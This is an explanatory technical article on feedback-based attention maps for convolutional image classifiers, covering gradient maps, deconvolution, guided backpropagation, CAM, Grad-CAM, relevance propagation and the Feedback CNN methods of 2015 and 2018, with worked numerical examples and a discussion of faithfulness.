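# Feedback-based attention maps for convolutional neural networks

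## Image classifiers, backward passes and attention maps

A feedback-based attention map marks the parts of an image that support one chosen answer of a trained image classifier. The classifier is a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that turns the pixels of an image into one number for each class it learned in training, such as "boat" or "horse". A second computation produces the map by starting at the number for one class and running back through the same layers towards the image, keeping the parts of the network that support that class and suppressing the rest. Researchers published five such methods between 2015 and 2018, alongside a wider family of techniques for tracing a classifier's answer back to the image.

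The network computes a number for each class, called the class score. A final step, the softmax, usually turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Backward methods usually start from the scores before the softmax because a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). The target class is the class whose score the map should explain, and it need not be the class the network predicted. For a photograph of a dog beside a cat, a user can request the map for "cat" even if the network predicted "dog". The attention map is a grid of numbers, laid out like the image, that gives the weight of each location for the target class. It is unrelated to the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models.

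### Convolution, ReLU and max-pooling

Most of these networks repeat one kind of layer, whose steps Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. The first step is a convolution, which slides a small grid of learned weights, the filter, across the input. At every position, it multiplies each input number by the weight over it and adds the products, so the response is high where the input matches the filter's pattern. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of responses covering the whole picture, and a layer has many filters. A hidden neuron is one unit in such a layer, at one position in one channel.

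ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, then replaces every negative response with zero and keeps the rest unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Many layers add max-pooling, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood of a channel. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus studied, the first layer has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and, after pooling, outputs 96 channels of 55 by 55 numbers. The second layer responds to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, the fourth to things like dog faces, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. The last few layers of a network are usually fully connected, meaning that each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below, and these layers no longer have a grid of positions.

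A strip of five pixels can illustrate the arithmetic. Their brightness values are 1, 3, 2, 6 and 5, and the filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, giving responses of 2, −1, 4 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0, 4 and 0, and max-pooling over the first and second pairs leaves 2 and 4. If the class score is the first of these numbers plus half the second, it is 2 + 2 = 4.

For this particular strip, ReLU and pooling did nothing except make choices. ReLU multiplied each response by 1 or by 0, and pooling picked one neuron from each pair. With those choices held fixed, the whole network collapses to

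(pixel 2 − pixel 1) + ½ (pixel 4 − pixel 3),

a plain weighted sum of the pixels with weights −1, 1, −½, ½ and 0. The same holds for a network of any depth, since a convolution is a weighted sum and a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. Real layers also add constants, called biases, which contribute a constant to the total. (The contrast normalisation in some older networks, Zeiler and Fergus's among them, is a further operation that does not fit the rule.)

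The choices depend on the picture, which makes the network nonlinear. Brightening the fifth pixel from 5 to 9 leaves the score at 4, because the last response rises only to 3, still below its neighbour's 4. At a brightness of 12, the last response is 6, so the pooling selects it and the score rises to 5. The weighted sum above, in which the fifth pixel has weight 0, would still give 4.

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a neuron's output, so it can switch the neuron off. ReLU acts as a set of gates that the input image determines from the bottom up. Feedback methods then select further among the neurons from the top down, according to the target class.

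### Gradient maps, deconvolution and guided backpropagation

The simplest backward pass computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. In the strip, the derivatives are the five weights. Simonyan and colleagues compute all the derivatives at once with backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, and take their absolute values. For a colour picture, they keep each pixel's largest value across the colour channels. The resulting gradient map of the strip is 1, 1, ½, ½, 0. A high value means that a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

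That expectation can fail in several ways. The absolute value discards the sign, so the first pixel of the strip, which lowers the score as it brightens, gets the same value as the second, which raises it. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, add that gradients are usually noisy, and that a purely linear classifier has the same gradient for every input. One can also take the derivative with respect to a hidden neuron instead of a pixel, which gives that neuron's contribution weight. The two pooled neurons in the strip have contribution weights of 1 and ½.

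Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to see which pattern in an image had activated a given hidden neuron. They set every other neuron in its layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse. Each reversed layer first undoes the pooling by putting each value back where the maximum had been, using positions (the "switches") recorded during the forward pass. It then applies a ReLU to the backward signal, and finally a flipped copy of the original filter. The image patches that most activated one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the channel responded to the grass behind the objects.

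Simonyan and colleagues compared the two procedures layer by layer and found them identical at convolutions and at max-pooling. They differ only at the ReLU. The gradient computation blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative on the way up. Deconvolution ignores that input and blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation, which lets a signal through only if both numbers are positive. Four neurons, one for each combination of signs, give the following:

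| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU on the way up | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Signal arriving from above | 5 | −4 | 6 | −3 |
| Passed down by the gradient rule | 5 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed down by deconvolution | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Passed down by guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deconvolution passes a signal back through neuron 3 even though that neuron's output for this image was zero. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the gradient rule takes its mask from the lower layers, and so from the image, while deconvolution takes its mask from the higher layers. Of the three rules, only the gradient rule keeps the negative evidence from neuron 2, which was active and counted against the class.

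Dropping it produces cleaner images. Springenberg and colleagues used guided backpropagation to get sharp reconstructions from high layers, even in a network without pooling, where deconvolution failed because it had no switches to use. They also noted that neither modified rule computes a true gradient. A more serious drawback for attention maps appeared when Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, ran guided backpropagation on a photograph of a cat and a dog, once for each animal, and got two nearly identical maps. A map that hardly depends on the target class cannot explain why the network preferred one class to another.

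### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Another approach gives up pixel detail and stops at the last convolutional layer, where the neurons respond to object parts but still have a position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, did this for networks of a special shape. Above the last convolutional layer these networks have only global average pooling, which reduces each channel to a single number, and one set of weights that combines those numbers into class scores. The class activation map, or CAM, applies the same weights before the pooling:

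M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

Here fₖ(x, y) is the output of channel k at position (x, y), and wₖ is the weight from channel k to the target class. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a plain sum over positions and set the bias to zero, so the values of M add up exactly to the class score. For example, a two-by-two grid might have two channels, where the first is 4 at the top left, the second is 2 in both bottom positions, and all other values are zero. With weights 1 and −½, the map is 4 and 0 in the top row and −1 and −1 in the bottom row, and the class score is 2.

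The popular networks of the time ended in fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to cut those off and train the altered networks again, in most cases at a cost of one or two percentage points of classification accuracy. Grad-CAM removes the need for surgery. Selvaraju and colleagues compute the weight of each channel from the network as it stands, by averaging the contribution weights of all the neurons in that channel:

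αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j), and the map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

S is the class score, Aₖ is the grid of outputs of channel k, and Z is the number of positions in the grid. In a network of the type Zhou and colleagues used, every neuron in channel k has the contribution weight wₖ, so the average is also wₖ. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same map as CAM, apart from the final ReLU. In the small example, the ReLU keeps the 4 and sets everything else to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative positions probably belong to other classes in the picture, and because without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object.

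In other networks, the averaging is an approximation. A channel that raises the class score in one corner of the image and lowers it in another may get a weight near zero. The maps are also coarse. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid is 16 pixels wide. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the Grad-CAM map and multiply it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation map.

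### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to divide the class score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score. The method starts by giving the output neuron a "relevance" equal to the class score. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed, and a neuron's own relevance is the sum of what it receives from above. With zᵢⱼ for the output of neuron i times its weight to neuron j, and zⱼ for the total input of neuron j, the basic rule is

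Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Suppose a neuron has relevance 8 and its three inputs contributed 3, 2 and −1, a total of 4. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the contributions gives the inputs 6, 4 and −2, which again total 8. The shares become very large when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.99, for example, total 0.01, so the shares are 300 and −299 times the relevance. One remedy is to add a small constant ε to the size of the total before dividing, which keeps the shares bounded but loses a little relevance at each step. The other is to treat positive and negative contributions separately, dividing each by its own total and weighting the two parts by numbers α and β that sum to one. With α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs in the first example receive 9.6, 6.4 and −8. With α = 1 and β = 0, they receive 4.8, 3.2 and 0. This second setting is the positive-only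 rule, in which the signal flows only along connections with positive contributions, in shares that sum to one.

For the five-pixel strip, the basic rule gives −1, 3, −1, 3 and 0. These values sum to the class score of 4, and each equals the pixel's derivative multiplied by its brightness. Rahman and colleagues cite a result that explains this match, namely that the ε rule is equivalent to the product of gradient and input in networks that have only ReLUs and no biases. Relevance propagation differs substantially from this product when it uses α and β or when the network has biases.

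### Feedback from a goal

The idea that a goal might influence neurons from the top down comes from neuroscience. In 1995 Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed the theory of biased competition, in which objects in the visual field compete for representation in the cortex because the brain cannot fully process all of them at once. The competition is biased towards whatever the person is looking for. When someone searches a crowded desk for keys, neurons that respond to key-like shapes respond more strongly, and those that respond to the mug and the papers respond less.

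Feedback methods for image classifiers imitate the brain's goal-directed attention, using the target class as the goal. If a picture shows a dog and a cat and the target class is "cat", the forward pass excites neurons for everything in the picture. The backward pass then favours the neurons that support "cat" and weakens the others. The brain can suggest ideas for designing such a rule, but researchers still have to show that the resulting maps describe the network accurately.

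The attention-map methods apply feedback after training, to a network designed without it. They leave the weights unchanged, and the network's ordinary prediction uses no downward signal. Other researchers build feedback into the network itself. The top-down attention module in *TDAM* (Jaiswal, Fernando and Tan, 2021) takes the output of a block of layers, uses it to compute which channels and positions in the block's input should get more weight, rescales the input accordingly and runs the block again. The module's parameters are learned together with the rest of the network's. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the module raised the accuracy of a common 50-layer network from 77.5% to 79.0%.

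Jaiswal and colleagues contrast their module with earlier schemes that added feedback to already trained networks. In their network, the feedback helps produce the answer and doesn't require a target class. Feedback added after training selects neurons by a rule the network never used, so the selection may not match what produced the answer.

### Localisation and faithfulness

Two easily confused standards apply to an attention map. Localisation is how well the map agrees with the annotated position of the object. Faithfulness is how well it agrees with what the network used, which Selvaraju and colleagues define as the ability "to accurately explain the function learned by the model". A map can meet both standards if the classifier recognises boats by their hulls, but if the classifier relies on something outside the boat, a faithful map will localise the boat poorly.

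Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found such a classifier in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses local edge patterns into statistics and passes these to a linear classifier. They used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test set with 20 object classes. Both systems did well on boats, with average precision of 77% for the network and 71% for the Fisher vector classifier. Relevance propagation showed that the network had used the outline of the boat, while the Fisher vector classifier had used the water along the bottom of the picture. Boats that blocked the view of the water received negative relevance.

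For the Fisher vector classifier, a faithful map highlights the water and so localises the boat poorly, whereas a map covering the hull would localise the boat perfectly but misrepresent the reason for the answer. Because the relevance maps come from one of these backward methods, it is useful that Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a picture of a shipwreck on dry land. The Fisher vector classifier labelled it "aeroplane", with strong evidence against "boat", while for the network the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat". This is only one picture, but it fits the pattern in almost all the boat photographs.

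Convolutional networks take such shortcuts too. The same network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each picture square, which in aeroplane photographs usually continued a plain blue sky. When Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

Researchers measure localisation mainly in two ways. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit when its highest point falls on an object of the target class, and the final score is the share of trials that are hits. Box error is the share of pictures in which a box drawn from the map overlaps the true box by less than half. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. To draw the box, Zhou and colleagues keep the places where the map exceeds 20% of its maximum and enclose the largest connected patch. A map that highlights only a dog's head scores a hit in the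 pointing game but will often fail on box error, because the head is a small part of the dog.

Human annotations cannot show whether a map is faithful to the classifier, because they record only where the boat is. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that a plausible map is not enough, and that a test has to alter the picture and measure how the model's response changes. Zeiler and Fergus had done this in 2013 by sliding a grey square over photographs. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian in a picture that also contained a tennis ball, the probability of the correct breed dropped sharply and the network predicted "tennis ball". The same test for the boat would cover the water and the hull separately and record which lowers the score for "boat".

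## Feedback CNN (2015): switching hidden neurons off to raise a class score

Feedback CNN was the first of the five feedback methods. In *Look and Think Twice*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2015) kept the weights of a trained classifier fixed and searched for hidden neurons to switch off to raise the target class's score. Their attention map is the gradient map of the network with those neurons switched off.

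### Two sets of gates

Cao and colleagues first rewrite ReLU and max-pooling as gates. The image alone determines which gates open, so an active neuron can pass its signal upwards even if it counts against the target class or responds to background clutter. They argue that this helps a network cope with many kinds of image, but lets irrelevant information through when the user cares about one class.

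They therefore place a feedback layer on top of every ReLU layer, with one further gate for each neuron. A neuron now passes its output on only if the image has made its response positive and its feedback gate is open. The algorithm chooses the feedback gates by their effect on the target class:

maximise S(I, z) − λ Σ z, where every z is 0 or 1

S(I, z) is the class score for image I with the gates z applied, and Σ z is the number of open gates across all layers. The constant λ is the penalty for each open gate. Keeping a neuron that adds less than λ to the score lowers the objective, so the search selects for a high score from few neurons.

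For one layer followed by a plain weighted sum, the solution is simply to open every gate whose neuron adds more than λ and close the rest. In a deep network, a neuron's value depends on which gates are open above and below it, so the search has to consider all the gates together. VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer classifier, needs about 13 million gates, according to *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018). The number of possible settings is therefore 2 to the power of about 13 million. Cao and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves every case exactly.

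### How the gates close

Their way round this is to let each gate take any value between 0 and 1. The score then changes smoothly with the gates, and the algorithm can improve all of them at once in small steps:

z ← z + α (∂S/∂z − λ)

After each step, the algorithm sets gate values above 1 to 1 and those below 0 to 0. The derivative ∂S/∂z equals the neuron's output before the feedback gate times the derivative of the score with respect to the output after it. When the gate is fully open, the second factor is the neuron's contribution weight. A gate therefore moves up when its neuron's contribution exceeds λ and down when it falls short. These small steps can end at a setting that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

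If two hidden neurons have outputs of 3 and 2 and feed the class score with weights 2 and −1, the score is 6z₁ − 2z₂, which is 4 when both gates are open. With λ = 0.5, chosen for illustration, and a step size α of 0.1, the first gate would rise by 0.1 × (6 − 0.5) = 0.55, but it is already at its limit of 1. The second gate changes by 0.1 × (−2 − 0.5) = −0.25 in each round and closes after four rounds.

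| Round | First gate | Second gate | Class score | Score minus price of gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 3.625 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 4.875 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5.5 |

A third neuron with an output of 1 and a weight of 0.3 would support the class, but by less than λ, so its gate would fall by 0.02 per round and close after 50 rounds. If the search stopped after 10 rounds, the gate would still be at 0.8. The relaxed gates can therefore end up partly open, and the number of rounds affects which weak neurons stay on.

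Cao and colleagues use a step size of 0.1 and stop after 10 to 50 rounds. Each round needs a forward pass to recompute the score and a backward pass to recompute the derivatives, so one map takes roughly 10 to 50 times as much computation as a gradient map. In the upper layers, they use only the sign of each derivative in the update, because they suspect that neurons in fully connected layers do not represent particular object parts the way convolutional neurons do.

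The paper gives two different initial values for the gates. Alongside the update rule, Cao and colleagues set each gate to the corresponding ReLU activation from the first forward pass, but in the implementation details they set every gate to 1. If "activation" here means the ReLU's on-off state, both versions give the same score on the first pass, because an inactive neuron contributes nothing even through an open gate. The versions can differ later, because closing gates in lower layers can activate a neuron that was inactive. If that neuron's gate is still open, its signal passes through immediately, whereas a gate that started at 0 opens only if the neuron contributes more than λ.

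### From gates to a map

Once the gates have settled, the algorithm holds them fixed and computes a gradient map in the usual way. If all the feedback gates were open, this would be the original network's gradient map.

Three pixels are enough to extend the example. Let their brightness values be 1, 2 and 4, let the first hidden neuron add pixels 1 and 2, and let the second subtract pixel 2 from pixel 3. The outputs are 3 and 2, as before, and the score is

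2 (pixel 1 + pixel 2) − (pixel 3 − pixel 2) = 2 × pixel 1 + 3 × pixel 2 − pixel 3.

The original gradient map is 2, 3, 1. Closing the second gate removes the second bracket, and the map becomes 2, 2, 0. The third pixel drops to 0 because it affected the score only through the neuron that is now off, which counted against the class. The second pixel drops from 3 to 2 because brightening it no longer raises the score by weakening that neuron.

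Cao and colleagues compared feedback maps with gradient maps and deconvolution on photographs that paired a dog with a cat, a car with a bicycle, and a zebra with an elephant. They used GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier trained on ImageNet, and supplied the correct class names. For the dog and the cat, both older methods responded to both animals whichever was the target. Deconvolution also kept much of the elephant when the target was "zebra". The feedback maps concentrated on the named animal and suppressed the other far better. Another picture showed a panda, a tiger, a gorilla, a lion and an elephant, and both GoogLeNet and a VGG network labelled it "comic book". Feedback still produced a separate map for each of the five animals.

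These are selected pictures, but their separation by class improves on guided backpropagation, which gave nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog. AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, produced less accurate maps than VGG, and GoogLeNet separated neighbouring objects best. Cao and colleagues suspect that VGG's two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons blur information about position. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2018) later conceded in *Feedback Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Localization and Segmentation* that the 2015 model "suffers from more noise" than its successor.

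### Looking a second time

The title of the 2015 paper refers to an experiment that uses the maps to help GoogLeNet classify images. GoogLeNet first receives the whole image, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and predicts its five most likely classes. The feedback algorithm makes a map for each class and draws the tightest box around the area that holds 95% of the map's total. The procedure then crops each box from the full-resolution image and resizes the crop to 224 by 224. GoogLeNet predicts five classes for each crop, and the procedure ranks these 25 labels by confidence and keeps the top five.

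Cao and colleagues tested the method on the roughly 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. It cut the top-1 error, the share of images whose first label is wrong, from 32.28% to 30.49%, a difference of about 900 images. In one of these, the first pass gave "Italian greyhound" and the second gave the correct "Ibizan hound". Top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the top five, fell from 11.75% to 10.46%. The gains were larger for smaller objects, with top-1 error falling by nearly 5 percentage points for objects covering less than 20% of the image.

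However, the procedure changes several things at once. If an object fills a 224 by 168 region of a 500 by 375 image, about 20% of the area, it measures only about 100 by 100 pixels in the shrunken image. A tight crop from the original recovers about 37,600 pixels of detail, nearly four times as many. The network also gets five extra views of the image, and extra views usually help even without careful selection.

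Three other studies, none of which used an attention map, give a sense of the size of these effects. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which introduced GoogLeNet, includes tests that average the network's predictions over 10 or 144 crops at fixed positions. Some of the 144 come from enlarged versions of the image, so they add resolution as well as views. *Multilevel Context Representation for Improving Object Recognition* (Kölsch, Afzal and Liwicki, 2017) applied the 144-crop scheme to AlexNet. *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (2013) combined five high-resolution networks with five ordinary ones.

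| Source | What changed | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Five crops chosen by feedback | 32.28% to 30.49% | 11.75% to 10.46% |
| *Going Deeper with Convolutions* | One crop to 10 crops | not given | 10.07% to 9.15% |
| *Going Deeper with Convolutions* | One crop to 144 crops | not given | 10.07% to 7.89% |
| Kölsch and colleagues | One crop to 144 crops | 41.83% to 41.46% | 19.18% to 18.82% |
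| *Some Improvements* | Five high-resolution networks added | 35.2% to 33.7% | 14.5% to 13.7% |

For GoogLeNet, ten crops at fixed positions lowered top-5 error by 0.92 points, and five crops chosen by feedback lowered it by 1.29. The choice of crops may therefore account for perhaps a few tenths of a point, and even that is uncertain, since Cao and colleagues started from a higher error and had more room to improve. Kölsch and colleagues gained less than 0.4 points from 144 crops, which shows that extra views alone can do very little. But their AlexNet was trained on images squashed into squares, while the test crops kept the original proportions, which may have limited the benefit. The high-resolution networks lowered top-1 error by 1.5 points, nearly as much as feedback did, but they also doubled the number of networks in the ensemble.

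The larger gains on small objects fit either explanation. Small objects lose the most detail when the image shrinks, but a crop restores that detail only if it lands on the object, and a randomly placed crop would often miss. Cao and colleagues report no comparison with random or central crops of the same size. Crops from ordinary gradient maps would be an even better control, because they would isolate what the gates add. Feedback had a lower box error than gradient maps when the true class was given (38.8% against 44.6%), so some advantage over gradient crops seems likely.

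Five maps at 10 to 50 rounds each require between 100 and 500 forward and backward passes per image, while the 144-crop scheme needs 144 forward passes and reduced top-5 error more. A better crop is evidence that the map located the object well, but it doesn't establish whether the map described what the network had used when it first classified the image.

### A map of an altered network

The main objection to Feedback CNN is that its map describes a different network from the one that classified the image. In the small example, the original network gave the target class a score of 4, partly because the second neuron lowered it. The map describes the network with that neuron off, where the score is 6. It leaves out the third pixel, which someone would need to see to understand why the score was only 4.

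The "comic book" picture raises the same problem on a larger scale. The feedback map for "panda" marks what could support that answer, but neither classifier gave it, and the map cannot explain why both scored "comic book" higher. In the 2018 version of the method, the gates can also strongly bias a network toward the target class. With "car" as the target, the score for "bus" fell heavily even though a large bus stood in the middle of the picture.

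A raised score is therefore poor evidence that an object is present. In *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Roads and Love (2020) tested a related technique. They inserted 512 adjustable weights into a trained VGG-16, one for each channel at a middle layer, and trained them to favour one class at a time, for 200 classes and five strengths of preference. Stronger preferences made the network recognise the target class more often, but also made it report that class more often in images that did not contain it. Unlike the feedback gates, these weights can exceed 1 and stay the same for every image, but the trade-off is still a reason not to read the gated score as a prediction. The re-classification experiment avoids this mistake because the ordinary GoogLeNet classifies the crops.

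Switching neurons off can also activate neurons that were inactive in the original network. For example, suppose a neuron in a higher layer receives 3 from one neuron below it and −5 from another. Its total is −2, so ReLU sets its output to 0. If the algorithm switches off the second input, the total becomes 3 and the neuron becomes active. A gradient can now flow through it to the image, even though it contributed nothing to the original class score.

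Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, examined how often this happens when researchers look for a small set of neurons that preserves a network's response. They built an algorithm that deliberately kept silent neurons and repeatedly removed the least important active one. When they kept the top 10% of neurons in VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images, about 69% of those neurons had originally been silent. The algorithm met its goal of preserving the response, even though most of the neurons it selected had not contributed to it.

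That result proves what can go wrong, but Khakzar and colleagues did not run the 2015 algorithm. They did test a more similar method, Wang and colleagues' gate method, and found that the starting values mattered a great deal. When all gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been silent, and the selection stayed near the originally active neurons, whereas random starting values moved it much further away. Cao and colleagues' implementation also starts at 1, which is somewhat reassuring, although their goal of raising a score makes the search more likely to move away from the original network.

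Wang and colleagues designed their method to explain the network's own prediction. It sets the gates to minimise the difference between the class probabilities of the original and gated networks, again with a penalty that closes as many gates as possible. The method needs no target class, and if the network was wrong, the gates have to preserve the wrong answer. It uses one gate per channel, about 4,000 for VGG-16. On average, 13.5% of the channels were enough to keep the network's top prediction. Preserving the original output answers the objection that the gates favour a class, but the 8% of awakened neurons show that the same output can come from different neurons.

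Khakzar and colleagues propose a stricter remedy. They score each neuron by the absolute value of its output times its contribution weight, both measured in the original network. This excludes neurons with zero output but keeps those that strongly lower the class score. Unselected neurons are held constant at their original outputs instead of being set to zero, so no ReLU changes state. The gradient through the selected neurons then describes the network's original response.

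Apart from the absolute value, this score is the same quantity the 2015 algorithm uses in its first round if all gates start at 1. Feedback CNN therefore bases its first-round decisions on the unaltered network, and departs from that network only as the gates change in later rounds. Part of the objection is thus about how long the optimisation runs, which a user could check by comparing the maps after one round and after fifty.

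A more general defence is that the gates can only weaken a neuron's output, never amplify it or reverse its sign, and the learned weights stay the same. The trained network could therefore already connect whatever the map highlights with the target class. That may be enough for finding a named object in a crowded picture, but using the map to explain a particular decision requires separate evidence that the original network relied on the same places.

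The objection no longer holds when the gates are part of the system that gives the answer, because a picture of the gate values then shows something the system used. Hu and Jacobs (2025), in *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention*, built such a system by adding the gate layer from Cao and colleagues to a network that classifies single handwritten digits. They kept this network fixed and trained a second one to set the gate values from a cue. When an image contained two digits and the cue was "left" or "right", the gates raised accuracy from 39.67% to 93.62%. In 15 of the 16 gated channels, the gates were open in one half of the image and closed in the other. In a harder version, the cue named a group of digits, 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, and the second network had to locate the matching digit. Accuracy rose from 34.96% to 90.52%, but the gates were much less orderly.

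## Feedback CNN (2018): selecting neurons and reconstructing the object

The 2015 method used a single search both to select neurons and to draw the map. In their 2018 journal paper, Cao and colleagues used a separate algorithm for each task. Feedback Selective Pruning selects the hidden neurons that support the target class, and Feedback Recovering reconstructs the visual patterns those neurons respond to. Both keep the feedback gates from 2015, but each gate is now set directly to 0 or 1, and the objective is the class score alone, with no penalty for open gates.

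### A linear network for one image

Both algorithms start with an ordinary forward pass. They then hold fixed which ReLUs are on and which neurons max-pooling picked, and replace any other nonlinear layer with its first-order Taylor expansion, a straight-line approximation around the current values. As with the five-pixel strip, this reduces the network to weighted sums, and the class score has the same form at every layer:

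S = Σ aₖ zₖ xₖ

Here xₖ is the output of neuron k in the layer, zₖ is its gate and aₖ is its contribution weight. ReLU outputs are never negative, so an active neuron raises the score if aₖ is positive and lowers it if aₖ is negative.

A neuron's contribution weight depends on the gates above it, and its output depends on the gates below it, so the result depends on the order in which an algorithm visits the layers.

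### Pruning upwards and recovering downwards

Selective Pruning starts at the bottom:

1. Open every gate, run the image through the network and fix the ReLU and pooling states.
2. In the lowest gated layer, compute each neuron's contribution weight and close the gate if the weight is not positive.
3. Recompute the outputs of the next layer up from the neurons that remain, and set its gates by the same rule.
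4. Continue to the top layer, then repeat the whole procedure for several rounds.

In the first round, when the algorithm works on a layer, all the gates above it are still open. The contribution weights are therefore the same as in the original network, so one ordinary backward pass computes them for every layer.

Recovering uses the same starting point and the same rule, but works downwards:

1. In the highest gated layer, close the gate of every neuron whose contribution weight is not positive.
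2. Set the weights of the closed neurons to zero, and use the remaining weights to compute the contribution weights one layer down.
3. Set the gates of that layer, and continue down to the lowest one.

The difference appears in a small network where two lower neurons output x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Two upper neurons compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 4 and h₂ = 2x₁ = 2, and the class score is h₁ − h₂ = 2. This score equals x₂ − x₁, so increasing x₁ lowers it.

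| | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Original contribution weight | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | |
| Output after one round of Pruning | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Output after Recovering | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Pruning closes x₁ first, which lowers h₁ to 3 and h₂ to 0 and raises the score to 3. Recovering closes h₂ first, which raises the score to 4. After that, x₁ affects the score only through h₁, so its contribution weight changes from −1 to 1. Recovering therefore keeps x₁, which lowered the class score in the original network, and this gives it a higher final score than pruning.

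Cao and colleagues saw the same effect in a photograph of an elephant and a zebra. Pruning produced a separate map for each animal, while Recovering showed much the same content for both targets. They explain that Recovering evaluates each neuron using weights it has already changed, so the method can no longer identify which patterns really support the target neuron.

### Limits of the local-optimum proof

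Cao and colleagues prove that both algorithms can reach a local optimum but acknowledge that neither guarantees a global one. The small network shows that even a local optimum may be undesirable. After one round of Pruning, h₂ is off, so reopening x₁ would raise the score from 3 to 4. If later rounds reopened such gates, Pruning would gradually turn into Recovering, starting with the upper layers. The published Pruning maps still separate the elephant from the zebra after several rounds, so presumably closed gates stay closed and the method depends on stopping short of the highest score.

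The linear approximation can also fail. Suppose two lower neurons have outputs u = 2 and v = 3, and the upper neurons compute p = u = 2 and q = 2u − v = 1. The class score is p − q = 1. In terms of the lower neurons this is v − u, so Pruning closes u, and the linear formula predicts a score of 3. In the real network, p falls to 0 and the sum for q falls to −3, which ReLU turns into 0, so the class score falls from 1 to 0.

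The version for deep networks also uses a different threshold from the listed algorithms. The listed algorithms close a gate when its contribution weight is zero or negative. For deep networks, Cao and colleagues use the layer's mean contribution weight as the threshold, to reduce noise. A positive mean closes some neurons that support the class, and a negative mean keeps some that oppose it. Both effects can lower the score, so a proof for a threshold of zero does not cover this version.

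In practice, the approximation works well enough for optimisation to raise the target's score. Cao and colleagues ran Pruning on a VGG-16 network adapted to the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2012. For a picture of a dog and a cat, the target's score rose, the scores of other classes fell, and all the scores settled after about five rounds. They also ran five rounds on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the true label as the target, and the average score rose.

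### Recovering and guided backpropagation

The 2018 paper does not mention guided backpropagation, but a single pass of Recovering with a threshold of zero follows the same rule. The derivation needs only the two definitions. Let R be the signal that arrives at a neuron from above, which is its contribution weight given the gates already set. Recovering keeps the neuron only if R is positive, so the feedback gate passes on max(R, 0). The signal then reaches the neuron's ReLU, whose state the forward pass has fixed. If y was the input to that ReLU, the signal leaving it is

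max(R, 0) if y > 0, and 0 otherwise.

This is the guided backpropagation rule of Springenberg and colleagues. Both methods handle convolution and pooling in the usual way and start from the same class score, so their signals are identical at every layer down to the image. Repeating Recovering changes nothing while the ReLU and pooling states stay fixed, because the top layer's weights, and therefore its gates, don't change.

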